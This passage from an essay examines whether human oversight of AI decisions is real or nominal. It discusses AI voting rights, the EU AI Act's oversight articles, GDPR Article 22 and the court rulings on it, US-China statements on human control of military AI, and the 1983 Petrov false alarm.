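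Sharing authority with such systems would raise a problem that human politics has never faced, because a company can copy a program. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving political rights to AI systems with moral standing, and calls this a continuation of the liberal tradition. But if each copy had a vote, anyone who could afford to run 51 million copies could win every election in a country with 50 million voters. One could therefore accept that an AI system's interests matter and still refuse it an equal vote, just as children's interests matter although they can't vote. Another option, which Nyholm's question leaves open, is not to build systems that people would have to wrong to be safe from.

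### What the law requires

European law is already meant to preserve human authority over some decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

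These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Article 14 is meant to give people real authority, so it requires that a person be able to understand and reverse a decision, not just sign it. But it sets no minimum time for a review. A manager with training, a stop button and 32 seconds per order would have most of what the article lists but very little control. The article also doesn't cover many uses. Buying steel isn't a high-risk use, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

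For some systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person adds very little if both accept the match without checking it.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

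Courts have looked at who really makes a decision, so adding a human signature doesn't necessarily exempt a company from rules on "solely" automated decisions. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in Uber's decisions to deactivate certain drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's automated score could itself count as the decision if a lender relied on it heavily when refusing a loan.

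These rulings come closer to protecting real authority than a rule that only requires a signature. But Article 22 protects the person affected by a decision. That person has to know about the decision and complain, and the human reviewer may then uphold the machine's decision. The article does nothing for a purchasing manager who has lost control of her department, and very little for voters whose government slowly stops listening to them.

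### What governments have promised

Diplomatic statements are much weaker than these laws. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no inspections or penalties. President Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. In its account, China said AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

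US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. A spoken promise can still matter because officials on both sides can appeal to it later. But it doesn't yet give anyone a formal right to stop a decision, and "involved" could describe an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target.

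Real authority over such a decision requires time and a source of information other than the machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm. If a rule had required only that a human sit in Petrov's chair, an officer with no radar to consult and orders to pass on whatever the computer reported would have satisfied it.
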